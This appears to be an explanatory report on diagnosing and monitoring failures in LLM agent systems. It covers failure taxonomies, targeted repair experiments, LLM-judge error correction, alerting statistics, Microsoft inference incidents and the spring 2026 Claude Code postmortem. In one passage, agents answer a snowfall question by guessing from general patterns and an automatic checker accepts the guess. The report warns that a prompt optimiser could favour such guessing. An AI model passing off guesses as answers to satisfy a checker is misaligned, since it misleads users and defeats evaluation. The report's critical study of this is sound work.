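| Broken constraint | Disobeys the task's requirements | Names the constraint and the conflicting behaviour, and asks for an alternative that complies |
| Stalled progress | Repeats steps; doesn't recognise when to stop | Points out the repetition and the unfinished goal, and asks for an action that makes progress |
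| Unresolved condition | Fails to ask for clarification; drifts from the task (with tool and access errors added) | Gives the evidence of the problem, and requires the agent to resolve it before continuing |
| Inconsistency | Acts against its own reasoning | Sets out the plan, the action and the outcome, and asks for a decision that reconciles them |

The software first uses fixed rules to check each step for signs of these faults, such as a repeated web address or an error message. An LLM judge then confirms or rejects these findings. The software returns to the first step that scores above a threshold and adds the repair message there. Luan and colleagues compared this targeted repair with five alternatives.

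| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Run the whole task again | 3 | 6.9% |
| Run it again, asking the agents to reflect on the failed answer | 3 | 4.3% |
| Run it again with general criticism of the answer | 3 | 3.7% |
| Add a general message at the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Add a general message at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Add a targeted message at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.1% |

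One targeted repair fixed 108 of the 536 failures, while up to three complete reruns fixed 37. The targeted repair did better than rerunning on all three systems, but left four in five failures unrepaired.

The experiment doesn't show how much the categories contributed. The targeted method differs from the random one in both where it intervenes and what the message contains, so a general message at the suspicious step might have worked nearly as well. The results are also reported by system, not by category, so they don't show whether, for example, the repair for stalled progress suits that fault.

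The researchers tested repairs only on failed runs, so the method's effect on runs that are going well is also unknown. The threshold was low enough for the method to intervene in all 536 failed runs, but in a live system nobody knows at that point whether a run will fail. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 successful debates between agents. A monitor that reacts to every suspicious step would therefore interrupt many runs that would have ended well, and might cause some of them to fail.

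Running a task again has a similar risk. When Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 repeats failed. If a team edits a prompt and one failed task then succeeds, that is weak evidence that the edit helped. The team needs to run the old and new versions several times on the same tasks, including tasks that used to succeed.

A rerun can produce a correct answer without repairing the underlying fault. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but the web pages that the agents retrieved didn't contain the data. In one rerun, the agents answered 30% but admitted that they had relied on general historical patterns. The automatic checker accepted this answer. With the two methods that gave feedback on the failed answer, the agents reported that they couldn't determine the figure. The checker counted these responses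 as failures, although they were more honest about the missing data.

### The case for changing the prompt

Prompts are the easiest part of a system to change. A developer can edit one in minutes, test it on saved tasks and undo the change if it makes things worse. Retraining a model takes far longer, and many teams can't retrain the model they use. A prompt can also partly make up for faults elsewhere, for example by telling an agent to try a second source when a website fails.

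The experiments above support changing prompts more than they first seem to. Better prompts matched or beat the new workflow in both of AG2's tests. The targeted repair in *Repair or Resample?* also changes the prompt, but only at one step of one run instead of in the standing instructions. It worked much better than general advice to reflect or check assumptions, which suggests that instructions are more useful when they refer to a specific fault.

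In 2025, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced GEPA, an optimiser that searches for better prompts automatically. It runs a system on sample tasks, then has a language model read the traces and feedback and propose a new prompt. GEPA tests the new prompt and keeps several good candidates, including some that do best on only a few tasks, so that later versions can build on different strengths. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, it raised the score of a system using the small model Qwen3 8B from 42% to 62%. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, reached 43% with many more trial runs.

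GEPA started from very basic prompts, so a team that has already refined its instructions should expect a smaller gain. An optimiser improves only what its score measures, so if the checker accepts a guess about snow in Chicago, the optimiser may favour prompts that encourage guessing.

### Faults that lie outside the agent

Prompt repair is limited because many failures don't start with the agent. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* records what went wrong in each failure and who or what was mainly responsible. Suppose a tool call fails. If the agent made up an argument, the agent is responsible. If the request was valid but the service was down, the cause is external. If the service returned a malformed reply and the agent didn't check it, both contributed.

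The study built its categories from the literature and refined them on the 1,196 GitHub episodes, which divide as follows.

| Mainly responsible | Share | Largest types, as a share of all episodes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 51.7% | Misusing a tool (14.9%), mishandling a constraint (5.9%), running unsafe code (5.2%) |
| Something outside the agent | 47.5% | An external tool or service (26.3%), unspecified external faults (6.4%), badly formatted input (5.4%) |
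| Both | 0.8% | – |

The study doesn't give separate totals for the model, the tools, the environment and the user's setup, but external tools and services alone account for more than a quarter of the episodes, and a better prompt can't fix a service outage. A better prompt may not fix all of the 51.7% either, because an agent can misuse a tool even when its prompt is clear.

The few visible repairs are consistent with this. Of 50 episodes inspected more closely, 17 had a visible fix. Ten of those involved external faults, all fixed outside the agent. The other seven involved faults attributed to the agent. Developers fixed four of these in the agent itself and three by changing the configuration, framework or documentation.

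These shares describe what people report on GitHub, where a crashed tool is easier to notice than a poor plan. External tool failures make up 26.3% of the GitHub episodes but 2.8% of the records from the literature, while planning failures make up 0.7% of the GitHub episodes and 8.1% of the literature records. A company can't assume that half of its failures are external, but it should find out the share before it assigns every failure to whoever maintains the prompt.

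Pitre and colleagues compared repairs more directly by changing one feature of a debate at a time and keeping the questions the same. Letting the agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on HotpotQA and a similar test. Giving them explicit roles had no detectable effect, and going from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures. Adding a hierarchy made the agents switch back and forth between answers less often, but the overall failure rate stayed about the same.

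On these questions, the agents mostly needed better evidence. Retrieval also reduced premature agreement on wrong answers without any instruction to disagree more, which is the repair that someone reading the failed debates might have suggested.

### Using the categories on another system

MAST covers only some of the failures that occur in other systems. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* compared its 65 failure types with MAST's 14 and found that 63% of the GitHub episodes belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. When someone examined 50 of the episodes individually, 78% fit none of MAST's types. Most of the gaps concern tools, services and the agent's environment. The gaps are partly due to a difference in purpose, since MAST makes finer distinctions about how agents work together.

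Even among teams of agents, the failure categories depend on how the team is organised. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep a private context, whereas MAST's systems share a workspace. Some of the paper's categories, such as "undiscovered capability", have no equivalent in MAST. Three of MAST's categories (lost conversation history, restarted conversations and repeated steps) don't arise when contexts are private. Repeated steps are the most common failure in MAST's data, so anyone who used MAST's list unchanged to monitor agents with private contexts would be looking for a failure that can't occur.

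A category can also change meaning as people reuse it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes forecasting agents that settled on a midpoint when trying to agree on a probability. The case fits no single MAST category, but the paper places it closest to 2.4, which it describes as agents interpreting the same target differently. In MAST, 2.4 means withholding information. Two teams that report counts for 2.4 may therefore be counting different failures.

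Later annotators have also agreed less than MAST's did. In *Repair or Resample?*, three people labelled all 536 failures with the four condensed categories. Their kappa was 0.62 for the main category, but only 0.37 for whether a run showed stalled progress. Stalled progress combines repeated steps with not recognising when to stop, which together account for 28% of the failures in MAST's data. The category people agree on least is therefore one of the largest, and its count could change noticeably with a new annotator.

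It is hard to decide when a second try becomes a fault, so Luan and colleagues eventually wrote a rule. Repetition counts as a fault only after the trace has shown that the agent's plan can't succeed. A first failed action doesn't count, nor does one justified retry or a retry with new information. A fourth annotator made the final decisions, and in 100 of the 536 cases chose a combination of categories and step that none of the first three had proposed.

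*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* reports a similar experience. Agreement in its pilot was only 0.3 to 0.4, before the researchers refined the definitions and wrote rules for borderline cases. A second person later labelled 150 GitHub failures and agreed with the original labels at a kappa of 0.71 for responsibility and 0.65 for failure type. The high agreement in MAST's original study probably also reflects the annotators having worked out the definitions together, which a company that downloads the list has not done.

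The broader taxonomy seems to cover new cases well. Of 69 failure records from 12 later studies, 68 fitted an existing type. But some types are general ones for cases with too little detail, which makes a fit easier, and all 69 records came from research papers rather than products in use.

A team can still save time by starting with a published list, provided it keeps Shankar's "none of the above" option and writes new categories if many of its own failures end up there.

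## Incidents in an AI inference service: alerts by failure category

An inference service, which runs a trained model to answer requests, can fail even when the model and the prompt are sound. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents in a Microsoft inference service into categories. Their categories are for repairing machines and software, but monitoring by category can also work for the faults an LLM judge finds in conversations.

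### 156 serious incidents

The incidents date from April to June 2025. Microsoft rates severity from 0 (worst) to 4, and the study covers every incident rated 2 or 2.5. It leaves out the less serious ones and doesn't report any rated 0 or 1.

| Category | Incidents | Most common kinds, as a share of the category |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine: the program that runs the model | 94 (60%) | Timeouts (40%), exhausted resources such as memory (29%), crashes (12%) |
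| Infrastructure | 31 (20%) | Wrong deployment templates (26%), faulty machines (19%) |
| Model configuration | 25 (16%) | Wrong or missing headers, the metadata sent with a request (81%); invalid output (19%) |
| Operations | 6 (4%) | Problems while rolling out a change (33%) |

Five engineers labelled about 31 incidents each, using written rules that two raters had tried out on a fifth of the data. When 31 incidents were labelled a second time, the two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1). Ranganathan and colleagues also report that about 90% of the labels matched. Both figures indicate high agreement, but they don't quite fit together. With the category shares in the table, 28 matches out of 31 (90%) would give a kappa of about 0.83, and 29 matches (94%) would give 0.89.

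When an incident had several causes, the engineers labelled it with the one mentioned first in the incident summary. This rule probably made it easier for them to agree, but the first cause mentioned may not be the root cause. Some of the "root causes" are also closer to symptoms, such as a timeout, which still needs an explanation.

Automatic alerts caught 115 of the incidents (74%) before a customer reported them. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), also about Microsoft, found that people detected 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other services. Alerts for generative AI also produced more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%). Generative AI incidents took longer to resolve, partly because those reported by people often went to the wrong team first.

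These alerts mostly detect requests that fail outright. Only about five of the 156 incidents involved invalid output. A web service returns a numeric code with each response, and the kettle reply would get the code for success. Google counts such a response as an error, but warns that only tests of the whole system can detect it.

### Timeouts, from alert to fix

Ranganathan and colleagues match four common causes with the repairs that the engineers made and the results they saw.

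| Cause | Mitigation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty machines or broken links between them | Restart the machines and move work to healthy ones | Faster recovery, fewer knock-on failures |
| Wrong headers | Standardise headers and check them early in a rollout | Fewer server errors during deployments |
| Connections that time out during long requests | Stream the answer, adjust how requests are grouped, and limit the queue | Fewer timeouts, more successful requests |
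| Unevenly distributed traffic | Reroute traffic and give high-priority customers separate endpoints | Fewer rejected requests, fewer customers affected |

None of these repairs changes a prompt, but a provider that doesn't write its customers' prompts would rarely record one that did. Except for timeouts, the outcomes give only the direction of change, because Microsoft keeps the raw data confidential.

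A request can time out while the model is working normally. When a request takes too long, the front end, which handles the customer's connection, stops waiting and returns code 408 (request timeout). The model later finishes and returns a success code, but the customer has already received the error.

An alert on error code 408 would reveal only some of the engine timeouts. About 38 of the incidents were engine timeouts, but only 16 incidents had that code. Even if all 16 were engine timeouts, more than half of the timeouts appeared under another code. Engineers therefore had to use more than the error code to assign the category.

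The main fix was to stream the answer, sending it piece by piece to keep the connection active. For one customer, the share of requests ending in code 408 fell 83%, from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.47% in March. Ranganathan and colleagues checked that no other repair or added capacity overlapped with the change, and report similar improvements for other customers who got the fix. They give no figures for customers who didn't get it, so the evidence is a single before-and-after comparison. Timeouts were still the most common engine failure from April to June. Some of those may have come from parts of the service without the fix, or from overload, which streaming doesn't fix.

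In a related case, a speech model under heavy load sometimes produced malformed output, which broke the software that read it. The engineers made the retries more robust and gave high-priority customers separate endpoints. A developer who saw only the output might have added formatting instructions to the prompt instead.

### Several causes for the same wrong output

*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a symptom can be weak evidence of its cause. Yu, Wang and colleagues classified 705 failures that users of the open-source models DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen had reported on GitHub before late April 2025. These users ran or fine-tuned the models on their own machines. Two people labelled each report independently, with a kappa above 0.92.

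The table compares the causes of crashes with the causes of wrong output, such as garbled or repetitive text.

| Root cause | Crashes (431) | Wrong output (239) |
|---|---|---|
| Environment: incompatible software, too little hardware, faulty links between processors | 53% | 29% |
| The user's settings or code | 24% | 29% |
| Damaged files or problems with low-precision numbers | 11% | 15% |
| The tokenizer, which converts text into units the model can process | 2% | 17% |
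| Other faults in the model's software | 6% | 9% |
| Unknown | 4% | 0% |

A crash most likely comes from the environment, so engineers can look there first. Wrong output has no dominant cause, so an alert for garbled text would be useful, but automatically sending it to one team would often be a mistake. In spring 2026, for example, one complaint about Claude Code had three causes.

Overall, about 45% of the failures came from the environment and another 25% from users' settings and code. These shares don't apply to a finished product such as the leasing assistant, because people who can't install a model report it on GitHub, while a tenant who receives a wrong date probably won't report it. The mix also changes over time, with wrong output rising from 14% of the reports for Llama 2 to 29% for Llama 3 while the share of crashes fell. So a team that upgrades its model or software should measure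 its normal failure rates again before relying on the old alert thresholds.

### When an alert should interrupt someone

"Every page should be actionable" is a rule from site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. A page is an alert that interrupts someone immediately. The rule comes from Rob Ewaschuk's monitoring chapter in Google's handbook, published in April 2016. Ewaschuk also writes that a page should concern a new problem and require thought, because software can carry out a fixed routine, and that a person can respond with urgency only a few times a day.

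Early in Gmail's history, engineers received an alert whenever the scheduling software dropped one of many thousands of tasks. They built a tool to nudge the scheduler, then discussed whether to automate the whole response. Some feared that automation would delay a proper repair. Google advises finding and removing the root cause of such repetitive alerts, or fully automating the response if that isn't possible.

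The Microsoft incidents show how hard the rule is to follow. In 75 of the 156 (48%), engineers took no action or only watched, because the problem was brief or the service recovered by itself, but someone still had to spend time on each one. In the rest, they changed code or settings in 44 incidents, added capacity in 15, restarted machines in 14, rerouted traffic in 7 and deleted a deployment in one.

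Some of the 75 may have needed a person to confirm that the problem was fading. For the others, waiting a few minutes to see whether the fault persisted might have avoided the interruption. The delay would do more harm in a failure that gets worse quickly, so it wouldn't suit every category.

For an LLM product, an alert that replies stating the wrong refund period have risen from 5 to 20 a day meets the rule better than an alert that the average rubric score has dropped. The person who receives the first alert can start by comparing those replies with the refund policy.

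### Why a category's own rate helps

Suppose a company grades 1,000 conversations a day and 8% of them fail, each in only one category. One category, wrong refund periods, makes up 0.5% of conversations. If it rises to 2% while the other categories stay the same, the overall failure rate rises from 8% to 9.5%.

Both counts rise by 15 a day, but they vary by different amounts when nothing has changed. If conversations fail independently, the standard deviation of a daily count is

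standard deviation = √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*))

where *n* is the number of conversations and *p* is the failure rate. For all failures, this is √(1,000 × 0.08 × 0.92) = 8.58, so the extra 15 failures are a rise of about 1.7 standard deviations. For the category, it is √(1,000 × 0.005 × 0.995) = 2.23, and the rise is about 6.7 standard deviations.

An alert set three standard deviations above the usual overall count would go off at 106 failures a day. After the change, the company would expect 95 a day, so the alert would go off on only about one day in eight, while the category's count would stand out on the first day.

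The overall rate would eventually reveal the problem too. If the other failures stay steady, pooling three days of results turns the rise of 1.7 standard deviations into one of 3.0. With this much traffic, the category rate therefore lets the company notice the problem a few days sooner.

Real failures often come in groups, for example when a search tool breaks for an hour. Daily counts then vary more than the formula predicts, so a team should check its thresholds against several weeks of its own data.

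### What the judge's errors cost

The calculation so far assumes a perfect judge. Suppose instead that the judge has a true-positive rate (TPR) of 0.90 and a true-negative rate (TNR) of 0.98, measured against human labels as for the leasing assistant. Before the change, it flags

0.90 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.995 = 0.0244

or 2.4% of conversations. Afterwards it flags 3.8%.

| Daily count | Before | After | Rise in standard deviations |
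|---|---|---|---|
| All failures, perfect judge | 80 | 95 | 1.7 |
| Wrong refund periods, perfect judge | 5 | 20 | 6.7 |
| Wrong refund periods, imperfect judge | 24.4 | 37.6 | 2.7 |

Before the change, about 20 of the 24 daily flags are false. The number of false flags varies from day to day, which hides much of the rise. Reducing them helps more than catching the few missed failures. Raising the TNR from 0.98 to 0.995 would make the rise 4.4 standard deviations, while a perfect TPR with the original TNR would make it only 3.0.

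A team can correct for both kinds of error with the formula used for the leasing assistant:

true rate = (flagged rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply this correction to LLM judges and credit it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, it gives (0.0376 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02, which is the true rate of 2%.

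The correction doesn't make the alert more sensitive. It subtracts one constant from each day's flagged rate and divides by another, which scales the random variation and the real rise by the same factor, so the change is still 2.7 standard deviations.

As with the leasing assistant, the corrected rate for a rare failure depends heavily on the measured TNR. A team that measures it on 200 sound conversations and finds 4 false flags gets an estimate of 98%, with a standard error of about one percentage point, which is twice the category's usual rate. If the TNR in the formula were 97%, the usual flagged rate of 2.4% would give a corrected rate below zero. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of a point would take nearly 20,000 labelled sound conversations.

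*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when a judge is little better than chance, because the denominator is then small. It also considers a method that takes the failure rate people found in a labelled sample and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's rates on new conversations and on the sample.

For an alert, having a person check the flags may be simpler. With this judge, confirmed failures would rise from 4.5 to 18 a day, a change of about 6.4 standard deviations. At Husain's pace of 30 seconds per trace, checking 24 flags takes 12 minutes. Doing this for 20 categories would take about four hours a day, so a team could check only the categories that matter most.

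### Twenty chances of a false alert

Each additional category is another chance for an alert to go off by accident. Suppose a team monitors 20 categories, expects 5 flags a day in each, and sends an alert at 12. If the counts vary only by chance, a given category reaches 12 on about 0.55% of days. The probability that at least one of the 20 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0055)²⁰ ≈ 0.10

so the team gets a false alert about one day in ten. Raising the threshold to 14 reduces this to about one day in 70. If a category's expected count rose to 20, it would still reach 14 on 93% of days.

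This works because 20 is far above 5. The imperfect judge usually flags 24 conversations a day, so a threshold of 12 would set off an alert nearly every day. Keeping false alerts across 20 such categories to about one day in ten would require a threshold of about 38 flags. After the rise, the judge flags an average of 37.6 conversations a day, so the alert would miss the rise on about half of the days.

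A team might still accept a false alert every few weeks in a category where a failure does serious harm.

### Failures that fit no category

Category alerts can't fire for a failure that has no category. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an assistant that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The assistant's judge scored simulated conversations on whether the assistant understood the customer's intent, used the brand's voice and personalised its replies. People who read the conversations confirmed 30 recurring problems, and half of these were in areas the rubric didn't cover. They included losing track of the cart, mishandling the order confirmation and ignoring allergies.

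The judge also wrote optional free-form notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the confirmation or the cart, but the judge scored 113 of those 114 under brand voice. In one conversation, a customer said they had a dairy allergy and then asked the assistant to confirm the order anyway, and the judge filed the problem under brand voice. A rise in that category could have sent the alert to whoever writes the assistant's tone guidelines, even though the fault was in how the assistant handled orders.

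None of the 125 notes led to a failed check. The automatic check failed a conversation only when the assistant gave no response or broke a fixed rule, and it did not use the judge's scores. In an earlier batch of 100 conversations, it flagged nothing, although a human reader confirmed 23 defects. The correction formula can't be used here, because a check that never fails a conversation for poor quality has a TPR of 0 and a TNR of 1, which makes the formula's denominator zero.

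Zhang and colleagues may overestimate the judge when they conclude that it often detected the defects and mainly lacked a place to record them. The judge wrote notes on 57% of the 220 conversations. Two people independently reviewed 80 of the conversations without seeing those notes. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, which together made 16 distinct conversations (20%). If the 80 are typical, most of the notes were false alarms, and an alert for every note would have overwhelmed the team. The simulated conversations also favoured difficult orders, so a real service would probably have fewer of these problems.

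Such notes are more useful in an "other" class, the judge's equivalent of Shankar's "none of the above" option. After checking the named categories, the judge writes a sentence describing anything else that went wrong, and someone reads these descriptions every week. Google advises against sending alerts merely because something looks odd, so the "other" class should trigger an alert only if it grows suddenly.

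"Other" should also be a separate category from "can't tell". In the study by Yu and colleagues, the 20 failures with an unknown cause were mostly crashes, and the reports usually lacked enough detail for a diagnosis. Better records might have helped to classify these failures, but adding categories wouldn't have.

An "other" class still depends on the judge detecting that something is wrong. To find what the judge misses, a person has to read random conversations, including unflagged ones. Reading 50 a day would take about 25 minutes. A new failure that affects 0.5% of conversations has a 22% chance of appearing in one day's sample and an 83% chance of appearing within a week. The reader also has to recognise the failure, and in the review of 80 conversations, one person missed 7 of the defects that the other found.

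### Learning what normal requests look like

Unsupervised detection looks for departures from normal behaviour, so it doesn't need labelled examples of each failure. *LLMRCA* (Tan, He and colleagues) uses this approach to find the causes of faults in a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. For each request, the software builds a graph of the system's parts, with data on response times, processor use, log messages and the texts involved. A neural network learns to reproduce these values for 1,000 normal requests. If it reproduces a value from a faulty request unusually badly, the software treats that value as a possible cause.

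Because some values look abnormal by coincidence, the software keeps a possible cause only if a chain of abnormal parts connects it to the request. It also uses the length of each request's input and output to estimate how long the request should take, so that a long answer doesn't look like a slow machine.

In one test, the researchers changed the prompt to ask for about 300 words instead of at most two sentences. Response time rose from 0.8 to 4.2 seconds, and processor use rose from 45% to 85%. An engineer watching only the machines might have added capacity. Among the possible causes, LLMRCA ranked the changed prompt first and the length of the answer second.

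The researchers introduced 42 faults of 10 types. On varied questions, LLMRCA ranked the correct cause first for 61% of the requests used to test performance faults, compared with 19% for the best earlier method. For faults in answer quality, it did so 91% of the time, with no earlier method for comparison.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because many of the faults were changes that the software could detect directly. It found the bad prompt by comparing it with the expected one, so it would have missed a prompt that was wrong from the start. Replacing one small language model with another also counted as a fault, though it might not make the answers worse.

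LLMRCA also doesn't detect unnoticed failures, since it ranks causes only for requests already known to be abnormal. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that its quality measures can't assess factual accuracy or errors in reasoning. One, for example, measures how closely the answer's meaning matches the retrieved documents. The kettle reply would probably pass that check, because a promise of payment in two days reads almost the same as one of payment in five days.

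## Claude Code in spring 2026: one complaint with three causes

In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem of 23 April, traces the complaint to three separate changes. Neither the model's training nor the servers that run it had changed. Programs that call Claude directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

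| Change | Dates | Layer | Models | Main symptom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April (later for some users) | Settings | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Caching bug | 26 March to 10 April | Harness | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Limit on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | System prompt | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

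### The lower default

The effort setting controls how long Claude reasons before it acts. More reasoning usually gives better results, but it takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February with effort set to "high". For some users the model thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so on 4 March Anthropic changed the default to "medium".

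Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic judged the loss acceptable. It announced the change in a dialog box and made the setting easier to see when users complained, but most users stayed on medium. After more complaints, Anthropic decided it had made the wrong trade-off and went back to high on 7 April.

Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) limits the 7 April change to Team and Enterprise customers and people who pay through an API key or a cloud platform. Anthropic lists the return to "high" for individual Pro and Max subscribers among the releases of 20 to 24 April. Subscribers who kept the default on a 4.6 model apparently had medium effort for about two weeks longer than the postmortem suggests.

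### The caching bug

Claude Code sends the conversation so far with every request, including Claude's earlier reasoning. A cache stores text that the model has already processed, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. After an hour without activity the cached text has gone, and the model has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic wanted to make that first request smaller:

1. The user returns to a session after more than an hour.
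2. Claude Code deletes the old reasoning from the conversation, once.
3. From then on, it keeps all new reasoning as usual.

A bug made Claude Code repeat the deletion on every turn until the user closed the program, so each request kept only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost its reasoning about the current step too.

Claude could still see what it had done, but not the reasoning behind it. It might, for example, retry a repair it had already rejected because it would break another part of the program. Deleting the reasoning also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users' allowances ran out unusually fast.

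Anthropic describes long-idle sessions as a corner case. Willison (2026) reports in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post about the postmortem, that he had 11 such sessions open, and he estimates that he spent more time in them than in new ones. For people who work this way, the bug affected most of their work.

Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They released a fix on 10 April. They later ran Anthropic's automated code reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the related code to read, but Opus 4.6 didn't find it.

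### The length limit

Opus 4.7 tends to write more than Opus 4.6. To shorten its replies, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that allowed at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic released the line with the new model on 16 April, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. The line also applied to the 4.6 models.

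The postmortem doesn't explain why shorter messages led to worse code. The model may use the text between tool calls as notes for later steps, recording what it has just found and what it still has to check, and 25 words leave little room for this.

### Why it looked like one vague decline

The three changes affected different users at different times. Combining the postmortem's dates with the release notes gives five periods.

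| Period | Active faults | Users affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Lower default | Those who hadn't chosen an effort level |
| 26 March to 6 April | Lower default, caching bug | The same users, and anyone returning to an idle session |
| 7 to 9 April | Caching bug, lower default for Pro and Max | Anyone returning to an idle session, and many individual subscribers |
| 10 to 15 April | Lower default for Pro and Max | Many individual subscribers |
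| 16 to 20 April | Length limit, lower default for Pro and Max | Users of all three models |

In early April, two colleagues could easily have disagreed about whether anything was wrong. One who had set effort to "high" and started a new session for each task would have noticed nothing, while one who used the default effort and kept sessions open overnight would have encountered two faults at once.

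Overlapping causes also make a successful repair look like a failure. On 7 April a Team customer got high effort back, but Claude still forgot things in old sessions, so the customer could reasonably have concluded that effort had never been the problem. By the postmortem's dates, there was no problem between 10 and 16 April, but a Pro subscriber on the default setting still had a real reason to complain.

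A single score doesn't help separate such causes. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that TrustedSec, a security company, measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks.

Nolan also reports that Anthropic at first implied that users were largely to blame. The company rejects the charge that it wasn't open about the faults. Many users suspected that it was saving computing power. Anthropic says it never degrades its models on purpose, though it did intend two of the changes to save time and tokens. One of these lowered quality as a direct result of the saving, and the other did so because of a bug.

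### What the tests covered

Anthropic began looking into the reports in early March but had trouble telling them apart from ordinary complaints. Neither its tests nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems at first. The caching bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and daily use by staff. Many employees were using a version with new features still being tested, not the one customers had.

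The bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour and then continued for several turns. A test that starts a new session for each task can't trigger it. A test that calls the model through the API would have missed all three faults, because none of them affected the API.

The length limit was a different case. The tests did include it, but they were too narrow to detect its effect.

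### Removing one line at a time

While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, a method called ablation. The length limit caused a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

The postmortem doesn't specify whether 3% means percentage points or a share of the original score, or how many tasks the evaluation had. A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose a model passes 80% of tasks without the line and 77% with it. If each version of the prompt gets *n* separate runs, the standard error of the difference is

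standard error = √((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / *n*)

With 300 runs of each version, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points, larger than the 3-point drop. Cutting that to 1.5 points, half the drop, takes about 1,500 runs of each. Using the same tasks for both versions and comparing them task by task would reduce the number of runs needed.

Testing every line of a 40-line prompt would therefore take about 60,000 runs for each model, and with so many comparisons, some lines would appear harmful by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because scores on the same evaluation fell by the same amount for two models.

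Anthropic says the length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. Removing lines from the full prompt can detect such a combination, which adding them one at a time to the old prompt can miss. In this invented example, two new lines are harmful only together.

| Prompt | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Old prompt | 80% |
| Old prompt with the length limit | 80% |
| Old prompt with the other new line | 80% |
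| Full new prompt, with both lines | 77% |
| Full new prompt without the length limit | 80% |

Removing the other line would also restore the score to 80%, so the test doesn't show which of the two to delete. The test can also miss harmful lines. If two lines both demand short replies and either one is enough to cause the harm, removing just one changes nothing.

There may have been other such lines. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that a Reddit user still found brevity instructions in the system prompt after 20 April. The user wrote a script to counter five faults and reported better output, which InfoQ takes as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis. But this is one person's impression, and the script changed several things, so it is weak evidence about any single line.

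Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to continue the ablations. It will also gradually release any changes that might lower intelligence, and have more employees use the public version.

### An outside audit of 6,852 sessions

Some users had measured the decline themselves. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyzes 6,852 Claude Code session files from 30 January to 1 April. Claude wrote the analysis from the user's logs. InfoQ attributes it to Stella Laurenzo, and PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identifies Laurenzo as the author of a similar complaint on GitHub.

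| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files that Claude hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible changes of mind per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These measures are much more specific than "Claude got worse". They describe an agent that edits before it has read enough, which is a plausible result of less reasoning. The postmortem supports the audit's claim that Claude Code reasoned less by default from early March.

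The three changes don't explain the start of the decline, because Claude was already reading only 3.2 files per edit in the week of 23 February, before any of them. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, pointed to an earlier change on 9 February, when Opus 4.6 began setting its own thinking length instead of working within a fixed budget. The postmortem doesn't count this change as a fault.

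The user's work was also changing. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time, but in early March they ran at least five, and sometimes more than ten, across more projects. By the audit's figures, the good period contains only about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 in the period from 8 March. Some of the difference could come from the new tasks.

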